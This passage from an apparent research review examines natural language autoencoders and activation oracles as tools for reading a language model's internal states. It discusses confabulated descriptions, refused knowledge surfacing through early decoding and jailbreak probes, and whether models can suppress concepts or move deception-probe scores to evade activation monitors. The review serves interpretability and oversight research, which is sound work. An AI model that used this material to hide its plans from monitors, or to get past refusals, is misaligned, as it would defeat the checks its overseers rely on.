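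The two papers' scores are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues trained their decoder on the LatentQA dataset alone, while the oracle also learned from classification tasks and from predicting nearby tokens. The oracle also had to produce real words such as "pizza", so the closest comparison is with the earlier decoder's scores on the shuffled version rather than its zeros on invented attributes. That decoder averaged about 3.5% on the shuffled version, so broader training probably did help.

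It is hard to say how good 14% is. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions correctly when asked in words, but scored near chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. So the facts may be poorly represented at the person's name. In Li and colleagues' larger set of invented people, even a probe trained on the activations averaged only about 25%.

The design rules out the main alternative explanations, that the answers came from the prompt or from the oracle's own knowledge, so the improvement over the untrained models must come from the activations. The secret words that activation oracles and the NLAs of Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered from Taboo models must also have come from the activations. These methods therefore recover privileged information, but unreliably. The oracle's accuracy is only 14%, and because nobody trained it to express uncertainty,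 it often gives an answer when it has little evidence.

### When a description is more useful than the text

In one set of tests, Bazzani and Mossing chose three attributes that help a model predict the next word but that a chat assistant has probably not learned to report: a blogger's age group, the period in which an author wrote a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They gave Qwen3-8B either a document, as the text-only control, or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in that document, and asked for the attribute in 32 different wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

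The descriptions thus conveyed something that Qwen could not or would not report after reading the text. This information was privileged in the sense that questioning Qwen did not reveal it, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which left less for the descriptions to add. The activation may also have held only clues, such as an archaic phrase, from which the verbaliser inferred the period.

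A second test was closer to a typical audit question. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then read an NLA description of the activation at the final square and decided whether the square had caused the mistake.

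Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes that improved NLAs elsewhere helped. The researchers suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An investigator who asks why a model acted as it did may therefore get a fluent answer even though the activation doesn't contain enough information to settle the question.

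### Themes, details and repeated claims

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. To find out which are more reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims, and checked each claim against the text. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, a claim about the theme might be that the text concerns the dynasty's historical records, while a more specific claim might name one of its kings or quote a sentence.

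Claims about themes were true about 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for other details. Most false claims were related to the text. For instance, the verbaliser might name a Joseon king whom the passage never mentioned. A verbaliser would produce this pattern if it extracted the general subject from an activation and filled in the particulars from its own knowledge.

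Two other signs help separate true claims from false ones. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstructor did. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting related ones hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences show up only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

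Repetition across descriptions can also mislead, because the same verbaliser writes them all and tends to repeat its mistakes. One NLA, for example, mentioned "book" for nearly every Taboo model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think unprompted descriptions deserve more weight than answers to questions, since a question gives the verbaliser information it can use to guess. One of the activation oracles they trained answered a question about a request to bypass electronic locks with an invented explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings raised or lowered the oracles' test scores by up to ten percentage points.

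All of these checks apply to claims about the input, which an investigator can usually read anyway. Investigators use an NLA to learn what the model is planning or suspects, and they have no text to compare those claims with. The researchers recommend checking such claims by other means. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

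### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description can be false and still identify the right activation. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, Chalnev's NLA produced a description at the word "She" in which Sarah gives away marbles. The names and objects are wrong, but few other activations involve a girl giving away things that someone is counting. This is how the NLA could pick out the right activation 95.7% of the time with such poor descriptions.

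To see why training allows this, let s(z) be the cosine similarity between the rebuilt vector R(z) and the original activation h, so that a higher value means a better match. A description identifies its activation if

s(z) > s(z′),

where z′ describes some other activation. An investigator also needs to tell a true description from a false one of the same activation, which requires

s(z) > s(z*),

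where z* is z with one claim made false. NLA training rewards a high s(z), but it never compares z with z*. If "Sarah" and "Alice" lead the reconstructor to almost the same vector, training has almost no reason to prefer the correct name.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October 2026, tests both inequalities on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one altered claim only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes chance. Altering one claim, for example by changing only "trademark" to "copyright", increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the activation by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to rewording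 than to a changed fact.

The comparison favors the NLA in one way, because the reconstructor's score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees. It also puts the NLA at a disadvantage, because the draft treats the NLA's original description as true, when many specific claims in NLA descriptions are false. If an edit replaces one false claim with another, neither version should win, and such cases pull the result towards 50%. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, not claims about the model's intentions.

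Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed individual claims to false alternatives and checked whether reconstruction got worse. For a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, it got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect the activation, since the same kind of test often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain. But a probe recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the specifics were apparently not in the activation, so the verbaliser must have supplied them.

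A LessWrong post from July 2026, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, seems to point the other way. In its NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of names, numbers and quotations had no support in the input. Replacing all these details with others of the same kind lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by 0.219, while keeping them and rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. The reconstructor was evidently relying on false details.

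The two findings may be compatible, because Dingeto changed one claim at a time, while the post's author changed all the specifics at once. Replacing Bing Maps with Stripe payments changes the subject from geography to finance, even if the surrounding words stay the same. So a wrong name can still help convey the right theme, as "Sarah" and her marbles did in Chalnev's example.

The post also cites an NLA counterpart to Li and colleagues' text-only control, in which a language model that saw only the source text wrote the descriptions. The activation could be reconstructed from these about as well as from the verbaliser's descriptions. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a description contains anything beyond what is in the source text.

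*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares this with an older standard of evidence, in which researchers test an explanation by changing the model's internals. When Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for Texas was active. Replacing it with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Researchers could check the explanation against the model's own behaviour, and a wrong explanation would probably have failed. An NLA instead tests explanations with the reconstructor, which has learned to work with whatever the verbaliser writes.

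The same paper applies this argument to evaluation awareness. An internal state that represented only whether a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark would respond to steering and to more realistic prompts just as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure did. The experiments support the claim that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but the description of that state as a belief about being tested comes from the verbaliser.

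### Training on deliberately false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers tested how much Claude's warm-start summaries shape an NLA's descriptions by corrupting the summaries and then training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B as usual.

In the mildest test, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, mentions fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a limited length, so words that don't help reconstruct the particular activation take up space that more informative words could use. An irrelevant opinion in the warm-start data is therefore unlikely to survive reinforcement learning.

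False claims about the text were much more persistent. The researchers asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was wrong. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The NLA trained on these summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normally trained one. Yet only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Even the normal NLA's share of true claims had fallen during reinforcement learning, from 21%.

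The false summaries still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and that may have been enough for the reconstructor. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The researchers used a small model and little data, and the claims from their normal NLA were true far less often than those from the NLA for Opus 4.6. The comparison between the two NLAs still shows that NLAs can reconstruct activations almost equally well while differing greatly in how often their claims are true.

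Rewarding accuracy directly works better. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model judged the descriptions, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Checkable claims became much more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA detected artificially injected concepts less often. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive. The LessWrong author rewarded names and numbers that appear word for word in the source text. The share of names and numbers that matched the source rose from 12% to 42%, and FVE stayed about the same.

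These rewards can only check claims against the input. They may make a verbaliser more careful in general, but they also encourage it to repeat the source text, which the investigator already has. Dingeto proposes changing the studied model instead, by training it to keep chosen facts in a form that a probe can read. In experiments on a small model, a probe could then rank a verbaliser's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, and the training alters the model under investigation.

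### Unfaithful text is still text

An unreliable verbaliser can still do harm, because a description's effects don't depend on whether it is faithful to the activation. If an activation only identifies a toxic chemical and the verbaliser adds a correct method for making it, the description is poor evidence about the studied model's state at that moment, but the method would still work. Similarly, an invented statement that a model has no hidden goal could reassure an investigator as effectively as a true one.

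The limited size of the vector also doesn't prevent the verbaliser from adding its own knowledge. In Li and colleagues' reverse test, the activation needed to convey only a name, and the verbaliser supplied facts that the studied model had never learned. A narrow reading of one activation can therefore work much like a short prompt, with the verbaliser's weights determining most of the output.

This makes the choice of verbaliser at least as important to a "no text" rule as the choice of activations. The reverse test also matters for the middle reading, which allows trained copies. The LatentQA decoder had learned about the invented people before it was trained as a verbaliser, and it kept that knowledge afterwards. A trained copy of a dangerous model could likewise put the original's knowledge into descriptions of activations that never contained it.

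## What knowledge decoded text can release

A model that has learned to refuse a request usually still contains the information needed to answer it. A verbaliser built from the same weights contains that information too, but it receives a vector and a prompt for a description instead of the question that the model learned to refuse. Its text might therefore include information that is missing from the model's native output. The most direct evidence comes from models that are now two or three years old, while newer studies address the question indirectly.

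### Refused requests and early layers

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied what they call latent misalignment, harmful content that remains inside a model after safety training. They gave 500 harmful requests to two open models from 2023, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, and kept the 169 that Llama 2 refused and the 157 that Vicuna refused. They then had each model reply again to the requests it had refused, using early decoding, which takes the first token of the reply from one of the first few layers, as the logit lens would, and skips the layers between that one and the output.

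Three people rated each reply as harmful, safe or uninformative. With early decoding, both models gave more harmful replies, especially Vicuna. They also gave more uninformative replies because the text became less fluent.

The ratings are rough, with agreement between raters at only 0.324 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reply counted as harmful if it gave even part of the requested information or seemed about to, and nobody checked whether the information was correct. The researchers had also kept only requests where most raters judged the original reply safe, and because raters disagreed so often, a new set of ratings would probably have found some more harm anyway.

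Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that early layers hold harmful information and that safeguards act in later layers. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first, because only the first token was decoded from an early layer. Some sample replies begin with a stray word fragment and continue in ordinary sentences. Early decoding may simply have stopped the model from opening with an apology, after which the full network wrote the rest using information from any of its layers.

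A second experiment used 100 requests that another model had reworded to sound less harmful. Llama 2 answered 39% of them in ordinary use and 40% with early decoding from the best single layer. The share rose to 55% when the researchers counted a request as answered if decoding from any of about a dozen layers produced an answer. They infer that different layers block different requests, though the extra attempts per request could explain part of the rise.

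Safety training can also affect a verbaliser. In the same study, the researchers first steered Llama 2 to see the user as selfish. They then inserted activations from a question about selling products that resemble popular brands without infringing trademarks, and prompted the model to describe the request. It instead wrote that it could not give guidance on harmful or unethical activities. An unmodified verbaliser may therefore still refuse, which offers some protection, but training it to describe activations could make refusals less likely.

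### What SelfIE and LatentQA brought out

Chen and colleagues applied SelfIE to the 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as it processed a request for help making a weapon. The model normally refuses such requests, but SelfIE's descriptions of its activations mentioned harmful materials at many layers and positions. The researchers concluded that alignment training only superficially hides harmful responses.

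However, the same model wrote the descriptions, so the activations might have identified only the weapon, and the model might have supplied the rest from its own knowledge. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on making models forget chosen facts, raises this objection to Patchscopes and avoids it by inserting activations into a model that never learned the facts. With activations from a certain layer onwards, that model could produce the answers just as well. Some activations evidently do carry the answer itself, although the test did not involve refused requests.

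SelfIE's descriptions also helped make the model safer. Chen and colleagues had LLaMA judge whether each description mentioned harmful objects, so nobody needed to read them. They adjusted one layer to make descriptions of harmful objects less likely for a single request, then tested the model on 388 other requests combined with a jailbreak. Harmful replies fell from 89.06% to 4.4%, and the model still answered correctly on 95.85% of the facts it had previously known. They describe this as erasing harmful knowledge, but a test with one jailbreak cannot show whether the model lost the knowledge or became more likely to refuse.

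In the most striking result, Pan and colleagues used training signals from their LatentQA decoder to push Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, towards malicious personas. Before this, none of its replies to 30 harmful requests contained harmful knowledge. Afterwards all of them did, by the researchers' own reading, as did 87% of its replies to 30 harmless, open-ended requests.

The altered model wrote those replies in answer to ordinary prompts, and the decoder never described an activation. The result therefore shows how easily training can remove a model's restraint, but it is little evidence of what descriptions of activations release. It also poses a problem for the middle reading of a "no text" rule. That reading allows sampling from trained copies, and the altered Llama was a trained copy that was far more dangerous to sample from than the original.

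### Newer evidence of withheld knowledge

The newer studies below show that withheld knowledge is common and that some of it is easy to find, though none of them involves asking a verbaliser for hazardous instructions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) compares ways of drawing out what Qwen3 models know but conceal about censored topics. The most effective were prompting techniques and fine-tuning for honesty, and the best of these also worked on leading open models. Someone who can sample from a model may therefore gain little from decoding its activations, but a laboratory that has banned sampling cannot use those techniques, so a verbaliser's output adds to what it gets from the model.

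Investigators can also recover some refused information without a verbaliser. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used jailbreaks to make three open models give numerical answers to questions they tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They then gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and trained linear probes to predict the jailbroken answer from the activations.

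For the strongest model, Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically around 0.7 and sometimes above 0.9. The two smaller models did worse, and their results varied by question. Many of these quantities have no reliable true value, so the probes predicted the model's answers, including prejudiced ones, rather than facts. The finished probe outputs only a number, but its training labels came from text the model was supposed to withhold. Probes trained on the base model, an earlier version that had not learned to refuse, sometimes worked on the chat model too. Using them would avoid the need for the chat model to generate the answers, but the base model would still have to generate them.

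Models also fail to express knowledge that they have no reason to hide. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book. For each question q, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method S puts a correct answer a above an incorrect answer a′:

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) / (number of pairs).

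If a question has one correct answer and four incorrect ones, and S ranks the correct answer above three of the incorrect ones, K is 0.75. The researchers compared scores based on each model's output probabilities with scores from a probe on its activations. The probe's scores revealed more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But the researchers had to supply that answer before the probe could rank it. The experiment shows that a model can recognise an answer it almost never writes, but it does not show whether a verbaliser would write that answer.

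### Attributes a model represents but does not state

The NLA tests by Bazzani and Mossing from November 2026 come closer to this, because the verbaliser had to put the unstated information into words. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's age group, period or native language better from NLA descriptions of a document's activations than from the document itself. The tests used 901 blog posts, 996 prose excerpts and 849 English essays, and the researchers had removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

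The withheld information here is about whoever wrote the input, not about weapons or the model's plans. Descriptions of activations from a private conversation could likewise reveal things about a user that neither the user nor the model had mentioned. A stronger model does well at inferring this information from the documents alone, so the descriptions add little for a reader who has both, but they reveal more to someone who can't see the documents.

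After long training, descriptions conveyed some things less well, including a book's period. Results for period improved again when the verbaliser could draw on activations from earlier in the document. How much unstated knowledge reaches the text depends partly on such design choices, so an auditor who finds no such knowledge in the text cannot conclude that the activations lacked it.

### How many bits the text can carry

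The limits that earlier sections gave for probes and descriptions follow from one rule: an output with N possible values carries at most log₂N bits. A text of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V has Vⁿ possible values, so its limit is

log₂(Vⁿ) = n × log₂V.

The table applies this to a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen's.

| Output | Calculation | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|---|
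| A yes-or-no answer | log₂2 | 1 |
| A choice among 1,000 options | log₂1,000 | about 10 |
| One token of free text | log₂150,000 | about 17.2 |
| A description of 500 tokens | 500 × 17.2 | about 8,600 |
| 50 such descriptions | 50 × 8,600 | about 430,000 |

An activation's capacity is also limited. One made of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each can hold at most 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. At 17.2 bits per token, that is about 3,800 tokens, so a single activation could in principle specify a text of several pages. A 500-token description can convey at most about 13% of what the activation could hold. Restricting the verbaliser to fixed options would lower the description's limit much further.

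Real text and real activations both fall far below these limits. The figure of 17.2 bits per token assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every position, which would produce gibberish. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) measured the reasoning model QwQ-32B's uncertainty about each next token in 115 million tokens of its own reasoning. Outside stock phrases, the average was 1.27 bits. At that rate, 500 tokens would carry about 635 bits instead of 8,600. NLA descriptions may be more or less predictable than this, but they are certainly not random.

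For activations, the best measurements come from vectors that researchers build on purpose. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, took a text, kept the language model frozen and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced the text. They measured the information in the vector as the amount by which it reduces the model's uncertainty about the text:

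C = H(text) − H(text | vector).

For Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, C averaged about 4,900 bits on passages from books, or 7% of the theoretical limit. The model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of these passages with at least 99% accuracy. Random words gave a similar number of bits but only 792 tokens, because the model could not predict any of the words itself. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) requires the model to reproduce the text perfectly when it generates freely, and reports slightly shorter texts.

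An activation from ordinary processing probably holds less recoverable text than a vector optimised to hold it. As *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) notes about a similar calculation, the usable amount depends on how well one model encodes information and how well another can use it. Still, the experiment shows that inserting one vector does not guarantee a short or vague output.

### Why the number of bits does not measure danger

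Bits measure how many possibilities an output rules out, so a false page about gardening can use as many bits as a true page about weapons. In the native-language test, each essay had one of nine possible answers, which takes log₂9, or about 3.2 bits, to specify. Qwen read up to 40 descriptions per essay, each of up to 150 tokens, with a combined limit of about 103,000 bits. Answering the question required almost none of that capacity, and the rest was available for anything else the verbaliser might write.

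A very small output can also be dangerous. Someone who has nearly finished a harmful project and is stuck between two options needs only one bit of information. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one option among 1,024. Limiting the size of each answer therefore offers little protection if an investigator, or someone who has gained access to the tool, can keep asking questions.

The measured rate of 1.27 bits per token can also understate how much a reader learns from the text. It describes how uncertain the model was about its own next token, and a reader may be far more uncertain. If a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt and the inserted activation fully determine its output, so the text carries no information by this measure. A person who did not know what the text would contain could still learn a great deal from it.

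The limit on how much information an activation can hold does not apply to its description either, because the verbaliser can add knowledge of its own. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 documents. An activation needs only about 10 bits to identify one of them, and the verbaliser can then recite it from its weights. The reader receives the whole document, which can contain up to 8,600 bits per 500 tokens.

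### Finding knowledge without releasing it

Investigators study a model's internals to find privileged information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* treats this as the only area where a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript. Privileged information includes the secret words and hidden instructions that activation oracles recovered, but also the dangerous facts that a ban on text is meant to contain. A verbaliser that could never reveal withheld information would be safe in this respect, but there would be little reason to use it.

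The conflict is sharper for some secrets. If a model has a hidden goal or has noticed that it is being tested, an investigator can learn what they need from a sentence describing this, and the sentence contains little that an outsider could misuse. But if the model has technical knowledge about weapons, a sentence that proves this may itself be harmful.

Investigators can often establish that a model has technical knowledge without having the model write it out. In the method of Gekhman and colleagues, people supply correct and incorrect answers, and the probe only has to rank them. A laboratory with expert advisers could use this method to learn how much a dangerous model knows while releasing almost nothing new. The laboratory would need labelled examples to train the probe, and it would have to hold the hazardous answers, which carries its own risks.

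This approach fails if the model knows something that the experts do not, because nobody can put the right answer on the list. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* connects activation-reading tools to the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, in which a model represents information that its outputs do not reveal. Free text might reveal such knowledge, but it would also be the first written record of it. A laboratory would therefore have the most reason not to generate the text when it could learn the most from it.

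## Whether the studied model can shape the decoded text

A verbaliser that fills gaps in an activation with plausible details may mislead an investigator, but only by accident. Text is manipulative only if something selects the words for their effect on the reader. With self-decoding, this could happen in two places. The studied model computes the activation in the source pass, and it might produce one that leads to a misleading description. The studied model or a copy of it then writes the description in the verbalising pass, and it might choose its words as the original would when trying to deceive someone.

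It would be difficult for the studied model to mislead an investigator through the source pass, because it would have to control its activations and anticipate how a verbaliser would put them into words. The model chooses the words in the verbalising pass, but its only information about its situation is usually a vector and a fixed prompt.

### Detecting a change in activations

A model that can tell what its activations contain is better able to disguise them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can tell what their activations contain. Lindsey made vectors for known concepts, such as capital letters, by taking a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the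 vector in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. In the successful trials, they reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so they could not have inferred the injection from their own text.

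Detecting a change seems easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models, which could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts. Standard tests may understate how well models detect changes. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suppressing the internal directions linked to refusal improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained steering vector improved it by about 75%.

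All of these experiments used artificial changes that the models had been prompted to look for. A model would probably find it much harder to recognise which parts of an ordinary activation would reveal a plan.

### Raising and suppressing a concept

Controlling an activation may not require the ability to report on it. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the word's vector. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about it worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the extra signal faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on what they wrote. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* describes a replication on the Qwen3 models.

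*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Most could strengthen a concept on command, adjust its strength and confine it to part of the task, according to *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a summary by the same researchers. They could not choose the layer where this happened.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, point out that models in the benchmark could weaken a forbidden concept until probes missed it in most trials, but only to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. The models had cancelled the effect of reading a word in their instructions, which is a different task from hiding a concept they are using. A plan to sabotage code has to be represented somewhere to affect what the model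 writes, so suppressing it would probably interfere with the sabotage.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that ranks words by how strongly an activation tends to make the model write them later, averaged over many contexts. The model can report the representations found this way, hold them in mind when instructed to, and reason with them. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

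The representations easiest to put into words also seem to be ones that a model can adjust deliberately, so a self-decoding verbaliser may depend heavily on the most controllable part of an activation. But a model that suppressed those representations to hide its plans might no longer be able to carry out those plans. Failed attempts at suppression can also leave traces, such as the word "damn", which the lens showed when one model failed to suppress a forbidden thought.

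A model may be able to add misleading content to the decoded text more easily than it can remove accurate content. Suppose a model activates the concept of cooking while it does something harmful. A probe for the harmful concept might work as before, but a verbaliser that writes four or five short snippets could use some of them on cooking and leave out the harm. This effect on verbalisers is a conjecture, but it would only require the model to activate an unrelated concept, which models can already do.

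### Learning to move a monitor's score

In those experiments, the instructions named the concept to raise or suppress. A model trying to evade a real monitor might have to discover what works. Baldelli and colleagues tested this with a version of neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. After each reply, the model saw a score computed from its activations and tried to raise or lower it. The researchers used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text.

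A model could succeed just by learning which sentences score well. To check for this, the researchers also had other models write the sentences, but still computed the scores from the first model's activations. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, on a scale where 100 points cover nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so the results gave no evidence that access to their own activations helped.

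The researchers then made each model repeat a fixed sentence, so that it could change the score only by processing the same words differently. They measured control as

C = τ(max) − τ(min),

where τ(max) is the average change in score when the instruction is to raise it, and τ(min) is the change when the instruction is to lower it. Both are relative to sessions with random scores. If a score drifts up by three points under both instructions, C is zero. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B showed the most control, with C at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4. For the other seven models, C was never more than 0.2 points from zero.

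The models did no better against safety monitors. Baldelli and colleagues trained probes to detect deception, false statements, immoral actions and three other properties, and had eight models repeat sentences that the probes flagged. On average, no model lowered the scores as instructed. Qwen3.5-27B showed a small effect, but only because it raised the scores more when told to raise them. Telling the models what the monitor detected and suggesting a strategy did not help, and neither did letting them reason first. The models had 9 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers do not rule out that more capable models would do better. Researchers have also used further training to teach models to evade activation monitors.

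These results are a reason to avoid native output, the studied model's own writing, in the source pass. A model moved its scores by as much as 24 points when it chose its own sentences, but by less than 2 when the sentence was fixed. If investigators take activations from the model's own writing, the model can influence them through its choice of words, even with no special control over its internals. Using text written by other people removes that option. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger in a typical audit, where the model would not get 20 rounds of feedback.

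### The argument that a verbaliser will be honest

Even if the activation is accurate, the verbaliser might describe it dishonestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss this possibility in connection with evaluation awareness. A deceptive model might lie if asked directly whether it thinks a conversation is a test, but they suggest that an NLA's verbaliser "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest", because its training rewards it for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. If it left out a suspicion of being tested, the reconstructor would have less information for rebuilding the activation.

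They also speculate that a verbaliser is less able to draw further inferences because it receives one activation instead of a whole conversation. That should also make it harder for it to tailor a lie to the situation.

The auditing game offers some support, since an NLA built from a misaligned model mentioned the motive that the model had learned to conceal. However, the model had learned to conceal it in replies to users, and describing a vector may not have triggered the same behaviour.

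The reward applies only during training. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. A tendency to lie about something that hardly ever came up in this text would have barely reduced the verbaliser's reward, so it could survive training. During an audit, investigators could still run the reconstructor on each description and look for large errors, but this would catch only lies that noticeably change the rebuilt vector.

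Small lies barely change it. In the Qwen2.5-7B NLA that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* examines, the rebuilt vector is typically about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and making one claim false adds only 0.06 degrees. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared distance is

‖h − R(z)‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

The loss is 0.1456 at 22 degrees and 0.1464 at 22.06 degrees, so one false claim raises it by about 0.5%. The light paraphrase in the same comparison raises it by about 17%, even though it keeps every claim true. Any penalty for the lie would be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary differences in wording.

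The honesty argument is therefore stronger for the general subject of an activation than for a single decisive detail. A verbaliser that never mentioned deception when describing activations full of it would probably lose a lot of reward. But "the model plans to report the error" and "the model plans to hide the error" differ by one word, so substituting one for the other might lose little reward. Investigators trust a claim more when it recurs at several tokens, which helps to filter out innocent confabulation. This check would not catch a consistent tendency to conceal something, because that tendency would affect the description at every token.

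### The verbaliser's starting weights and prompt

The worry about dishonesty arises because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the studied model, but that copy may come from an earlier stage of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs for their most capable models usually start from a snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. Such a verbaliser would lack dispositions that the studied model acquired later but would share any that came from pretraining.

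The prompt gives the verbaliser the role of "a meticulous AI researcher conducting an important investigation" into activation vectors from a language model, and includes a request to explain the vector. From this, a copy of a deceptive model could infer that someone was investigating a language model and would read what it wrote. The prompt does not include the fact that the vector comes from a model like the verbaliser, though a capable copy might guess this.

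The prompt's mention of an investigation may matter less after training. The prompt is identical in every training example, so the verbaliser may learn to treat it as a cue to start describing, and its meaning may have little effect. A prompt that did not mention an investigation would remove this uncertainty and might work just as well.

### Untrained self-decoding has no such reward

Patchscopes and SelfIE use the studied model as it is, so it has not been trained to describe activations completely. Its usual tendencies can also affect its descriptions. When Llama 2 was prompted to describe an activation, for example, it instead refused to help with anything harmful.

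The main protection against a model shaping the decoded text is that it may not realise it is interpreting its own internal states. Lindsey remarks that these methods in a sense "trick" a model into doing this without knowing it. SelfIE, for instance, presents the activation as a user's message and asks for a summary. A model that believes it is summarising a user's message has no reason to alter the summary to protect itself.

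Lindsey's own experiments make this protection look less secure. They showed that some models can notice when a foreign vector is put into their activations, which SelfIE also does. The models noticed only about a fifth of the time, and only after being told it might happen, so an ordinary SelfIE prompt is much less likely to alert them. But the most capable models in the study, Opus 4 and 4.1, were also the best at noticing injections, so untrained self-decoding may become less trustworthy as models improve. The NLA reward does not depend on keeping the verbaliser unaware, although it has the weaknesses described above.

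### Oracles with blind spots

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so training penalises them for wrong answers, including dishonest ones. They can still learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a suspect model's own activations made it worse at reading that model.

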